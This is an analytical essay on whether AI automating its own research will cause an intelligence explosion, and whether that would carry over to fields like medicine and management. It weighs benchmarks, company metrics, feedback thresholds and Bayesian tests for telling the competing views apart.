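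Anthropic's figure of 26% for AI's share of its research and development comes from its R&D Automation Index, which relies on ratings by the company's own models. In September, the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. That isn't surprising, even if the index is accurate. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. The outside estimate that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in 2026 covers only certain tasks, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the company's finding.

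Naam had argued years earlier that the singularity was further away than it appeared. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets OpenAI's results as showing flat performance on the company's real research tasks. If he is right, progress on benchmarks has not been carrying over to that work, which is what we would expect from Reed's argument, even inside an AI company.

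Kirgis and colleagues tested whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents questions from two machine learning papers that hadn't yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, newer models have come out since, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Even so, the agents succeeded at the programming but failed at the research, which depends on judgement that no automatic test can check exactly.

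Together these results suggest that AI has taken over much of the engineering in AI research but not the work of deciding what is worth doing. That leaves a share of the work that only humans can do, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes. Even if small, this share might hold back the whole process, but it might also disappear within a few generations of models.

### Algorithms or data?

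Even a high r could mislead if past progress depended on new data that an AI working alone couldn't obtain. Forethought counts both better algorithms and better data as software improvements. Grouping them is reasonable for measuring progress, but it hides a difference that matters to Reed. An AI confined to a data centre can invent an algorithm but can't find out how patients respond to a new treatment.

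Forethought's own example of a major software advance is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned models that imitated internet text into useful assistants. The method was new, but it also needed people to judge the models' answers, so some of the improvement came from information they supplied. An AI working alone would have needed another source for that information.

No estimate of r cleanly separates the contribution of algorithms from that of data, but the split could decide whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose half of the doublings behind an r of 1.4 came from data that only people could supply. If an isolated AI couldn't replace that data, its r would be 0.7, and progress would slow down.

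In programming and mathematics, an AI could generate much of its own training data, because it can write new problems and check its answers. Language models already produce some of theirs. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and he thinks performance may level off on tasks without such checks. He adds that even unlimited efficiency might therefore leave an AI below human level at some kinds of work.

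### From AI research to medicine, war and management

An explosion in AI research could help other fields in two ways. Some skills apply directly, since an AI that is excellent at programming and statistics can use both on medical records or military software. AI research could also produce a better method of learning, which would help the AI with work it has never done.

In medicine, the direct gains would mostly be in analysis, such as searching genetic data or designing molecules. Even if an AI became a thousand times better at AI research, the long-term effects of a drug that nobody has taken would still be unknown.

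War may get more of the benefit immediately, because breaking into computers is programming work and gives quick feedback. An AI company could develop a dangerous cyber weapon without learning anything about tanks or supply lines. Planning a campaign, however, depends on how an enemy will react. Ord mentions that even a perfect reasoner would find some situations too one-sided to win, and that the behaviour of other agents can be too hard to predict.

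Ord thinks training data often lacks information that people can't put into words or that makes sense only in one workplace. Management depends heavily on this kind of information. For example, a manager may know which employee to ask about a problem, or that a customer's complaint is really about something else. Better algorithms can't recover such facts from text that doesn't contain them, although an AI could learn some of them quickly once it worked in the company.

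A better learning method might therefore matter more than any directly transferable skill. People learn medicine or management from far fewer examples than today's models need, so we have no reason to think such a method is impossible. If automated researchers found one, an AI might become a competent doctor after about as much experience as a human trainee gets, and the company could then copy what it had learned to every other hospital. The AI would still have to get that experience from real patients.

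## What observations would tell the two views apart?

Both sides expect AI to keep getting better at AI research, but they disagree about how quickly that will carry over to fields such as medicine and management. An observation helps to decide between them only if one side had more reason to expect it than the other. If automated researchers invented a much better learning method, outsiders might at first notice only another year of good progress in AI.

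### How much an observation should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability on the explosion view / probability on the critics' view)

If a company showed that a model with no practice at negotiation, and no records of real negotiations, gets better prices from suppliers than experienced buyers do, that would be evidence for the explosion view. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.6 on the explosion view and 0.2 on the critics' view (both numbers are invented). The result is then three times as likely on the explosion view, so if you started out thinking the two views were equally likely, you would now give the explosion view a probability of 75%.

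Failure would also be evidence, because its probability is 0.4 if the explosion view is right and 0.8 if the critics are right. Even odds would become two to one in the critics' favour.

Now suppose a model sets a new record on a programming benchmark, and that this had a probability of 0.95 on the explosion view and 0.9 on the critics' view. The chance of the explosion view would rise from 50% to 51%. Ten such records would raise the odds in its favor to only 1.7 to one, and even that figure assumes the records are independent, although one improved model often breaks several at once.

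### Records, spending and the share of code

Record scores are weak evidence because Reed expects them too, in a Goodhart singularity.

Spending doesn't tell the two views apart either. Companies would buy more chips if they expected an explosion, but also if AI were just a useful product. Reed's forecast, in which these companies move into one industry after another, would also be expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That is good evidence that the company finds its coding models useful, which Reed doesn't dispute.

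The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence for the same reason. Anthropic also reports that the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't have to mean faster research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that AI can take a growing part in research without starting a sustained process of self-improvement.

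Even rapid progress in general would not clearly tell the two views apart. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev uses a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. It compares how much a gain in AI's research ability speeds up later research with how quickly further gains get harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In his simplest model, extra chips and staff speed up progress without changing this number.

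A number above 1 may also be hard to notice at first. If the number were 1.2 and each cycle took six months, Burtsev's formula implies that a small extra gain would take at least 1.9 years to double. Anyone watching benchmark scores could easily mistake such slow growth for ordinary progress.

### Five tests

The tests below concern matters on which the two views differ more.

| Test | Would count for an explosion | Would count for the critics | Latest reading |
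|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in fields where nobody collected practice data | A new model learns unfamiliar work about as quickly as a person | It stays poor until developers collect records of the work | On unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% in the same setup, but the games have fixed rules |
| Benchmark scores against users' judgements, over successive models | Users notice most of each gain | Scores rise while users' judgements level off | In METR's code reviews, approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, which could be chance |
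| Software progress on fixed computing power, as AI does more of the research | Progress keeps speeding up over several generations | It speeds up only where computers can check the answers, or soon slows again | By one rough estimate, the feedback has about 60% of the strength it needs |
| Training inside the laboratory against training with deployment data, at equal computing power | Both models do about equally well outside programming | The model with deployment data does much better | Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data |
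| Physical tasks after a jump in software ability | Performance improves within months, with little new physical data | It improves only as fast as machines gather experience | Claude's protein designs may have halved the laboratory testing needed, but mid-2025 models gave laboratory novices no clear advantage |

The result on unfamiliar games best supports the case for an explosion. A stricter test would use real work, such as handling complaints according to a company's unwritten procedures. Researchers would record how many attempts each new model needs to match a competent trainee. If that number fell steeply from model to model without anyone collecting data on such work, Reed's first premise, that getting good at most things takes practice, would matter much less.

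A widening gap between benchmark scores and users' judgements doesn't by itself support the critics. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a benchmark, and users accept 40%, 52% and 64% of their work. The gap has grown from 20 points to 26, but acceptance has risen 24 points while scores have risen 30. If users had instead accepted 40%, 43% and 44%, most of the gain in scores would not have reflected work that users found better.

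### How strong does the feedback have to be?

For progress on fixed computing power, Cunningham and colleagues calculate an explicit threshold. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch's capabilities index. For AI alone to supply the next tripling of research effort, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and at that rate seven points would less than double research effort.

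This result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. The tripling covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. For the whole training process, the listed estimates run from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If you put 10 into the same formula, the threshold drops to about 7%, and AI progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. But research effort has probably more than tripled recently, given OpenAI's 100-fold increase, and that would push the threshold back up. Until companies publish better figures, I wouldn't put much weight on which side of the threshold AI progress appears to be.

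Researchers also have to measure efficiency at a fixed scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs that used 30 times as much computing power. A company that moved to larger experiments could therefore report faster progress without discovering anything new.

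A short burst of gains wouldn't be enough either. By Amdahl's law, if AI improves only one of two processes that each use half the computing in a training run, efficiency can at most double. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue across a series of systems, each helping to build the next. To check for the most extreme kind of explosion that Ord describes, outsiders would also need to know how long each round took.

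Even if AI passed this test, the critics could still be right about other fields. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a model in which a "narrow" ability to improve algorithms feeds back into research, while a "broad" ability affects the economy but has no feedback effect. The condition for accelerating algorithmic progress doesn't include the broad ability, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while the rest of the economy gained little.

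### Two copies of one model

The most direct test of Reed's argument would compare two copies of the same model. Automated researchers would train one on problems, simulations and tests they had made themselves. Developers would train the other, with the same amount of computation, on records of what happened when earlier models did real jobs. Outside professionals would then judge both copies' work in several fields without knowing which copy had produced it.

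If the laboratory copy improved nine-tenths as much as the other copy at purchasing or patient care, Reed would be wrong about those fields. If it improved only a tenth as much, an AI company couldn't make much progress in them without deployment. The comparison would somewhat favour the laboratory copy, because the original model would already have learned from earlier users.

Existing evidence on data is less direct. Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge for the view that models get more from the same computing power mostly because of better data, not better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ho and others for the argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a data shortage might not slow AI progress. Neither claim shows which view is right, because better data can mean carefully filtered web text or problems written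 by an AI, and a sealed laboratory could produce both.

For physical tasks, telling the two views apart requires knowing where the robots' training data came from. Suppose household robots improve greatly in the year after a jump in software ability. If developers trained them in simulation, or with recordings from ten homes instead of a thousand, the improvement supports the explosion view. Reed would expect the same improvement if a company had first sent 100,000 robots into people's houses to collect data.

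### Can new data settle the dispute?

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and justifies preparation now. But they disagreed about how likely it is, and the report warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement.

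The two views are hard to tell apart by observation because both sides have assumptions that let them explain away surprises. In 2025, leading models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict a rapid catch-up. If AI automates more and more research tasks, one person may see a feedback loop getting stronger, while another may think AI is using up the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and that progress will soon stall.

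Toner and colleagues describe four ways the automation of research could go. As AI does more of the work, research could keep getting faster, or the returns could shrink and progress level off. The tasks AI can't do could also hold progress back. Or people could keep finding new kinds of work that research needs and AI can't yet do, so that progress is fast but still depends on them. All four would look the same in the early years, with AI doing more and more of the research.

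The workshop also discussed whether skill at AI research would carry over to other work. Some participants thought it obviously would, while others expected AI companies to need costly data from each new field. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether models need fewer examples to learn a new task as AI research becomes more automated, and how well training in simulation works in the real world. These measurements would be much more useful for this dispute than another programming score.

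Their list of indicators is less well suited to it. They mark three as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now:

- how long a task AI can complete, measured in human working time
- how fast AI research is advancing, for example by how much computing a given level of performance takes
- what AI researchers say about their own work with AI

All three are mostly about the speed of AI research. The indicators closest to the critics' concerns, such as performance on messy tasks with vague goals and the ability to learn new facts and skills on the job, are harder to measure. Toner and colleagues also knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or setting a research programme's direction. They warn that evidence about these abilities might appear only shortly before full automation.

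I think the report is a little too pessimistic about what we can learn from data. The mouse-and-keyboard example is inconclusive partly because it includes no advance prediction. If one person had said that models would use a computer as well as an office worker within 18 months, and another had said they wouldn't, the result would have counted against one of them.

### Proposals for measuring automation

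Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 ways to measure how far AI research is automated and the effects of that automation. Some need experiments, such as comparing teams of people, teams of AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks. Others use company records, such as how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to computing. If researchers spent more and more of their day directing and checking AI, that would be stronger evidence of automation than a count of lines of code.

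Several of the measurements could mislead on their own. A company might employ more researchers as automation advances, because people become more valuable until AI can do the whole job. Researchers may overestimate how much a new tool helps them, or take it for granted and report a smaller benefit. Efficiency can also improve while the best possible performance stays the same. For example, scoring 50% on a benchmark might get cheaper every year while no model gets beyond 75%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using the measurements together.

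Cunningham and colleagues would also like AI companies to publish the computing power used to train models since 2024, along with their research spending on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ideally, companies would give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power and compare the results. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they could work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would be some evidence of whether a shortage of chips could stop a software intelligence explosion.

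These proposals would show how far automation has gone and how much it speeds up AI research, but would give much less evidence about whether the resulting AI could run a factory.

### When companies report their own results

Most of this information comes from AI companies, which choose what to measure and publish. For instance, Anthropic's own models rate the work for its automation index. According to Toner and colleagues, companies' disclosures are patchy, partly because some of the information is commercially sensitive and partly because companies may share figures that help attract investors. New transparency rules in the European Union and California do little to change this.

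Selective publication can weaken strong evidence. Suppose a company runs five independent trials like the negotiation trial, each in a different field, and announces only its successes. The chance of at least one success is 99% on the explosion view and 67% on the critics' view. If you learn only that the company had a success, even odds should move to about 1.5 to one, not three to one. A company could fix this by announcing every trial before it starts, or by letting an outside evaluator choose the fields.

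Deployment and research also advance together, so their effects are hard to separate. If a company's next model is much better at medicine, Reed can credit the users while his opponents credit the research. It might help to study a model that a company uses only internally for a long time, because outsiders wouldn't be correcting its mistakes. But the model would still have learned from earlier models' users, so studying it would be a poor substitute for training two copies differently.

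### Narrow successes and later dates

Critics can protect their view by calling each success narrow. After AI mastered Go, they could say that Go has exact rules, and they can say the same about programming and mathematics. This isn't always an excuse, since Reed named programming as an exception before the results of late 2026. He also predicted that an isolated data centre won't produce certain things, including a cure for Alzheimer's disease and mosquito-sized killer drones. But if those predictions failed, we would find out too late for the answer to be of much use, so critics also need to name easier tasks that an isolated AI will fail at.

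Arvind Narayanan, who argues with Sayash Kapoor that AI will spread gradually like other technologies, reportedly said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. The source is a commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, and people could disagree about what "fairly general" means. Agreeing in advance on a list of 50 errands for the assistant would make this a much better test.

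Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote an article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year improvement. This disagreement can be tested only if both sides agree on when AI research counts as automated.

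Proponents could also explain away a failed prediction by disputing whether its starting condition was met. Reed quotes a prediction from *AI 2027* that AI will be vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task within a year of coding being fully automated. If the year passes without superintelligence, a defender can say that coding wasn't fully automated because people still reviewed some of the work. To prevent this, forecasters could define the starting point now, perhaps as the first six-month period in which a company's engineers neither write nor correct any code.

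Each year without a visible intelligence explosion is also evidence against the explosion view. Suppose that view implies a 10% chance each year that an explosion becomes visible, and the critics' view implies almost none. If the two views start out equally likely, one year without an explosion barely changes the odds, but the probability of the explosion view falls to 37% after five such years and 26% after ten. Forecasters may have good reasons to move a date back, but if they do so every year and remain just as confident, they are ignoring this evidence.
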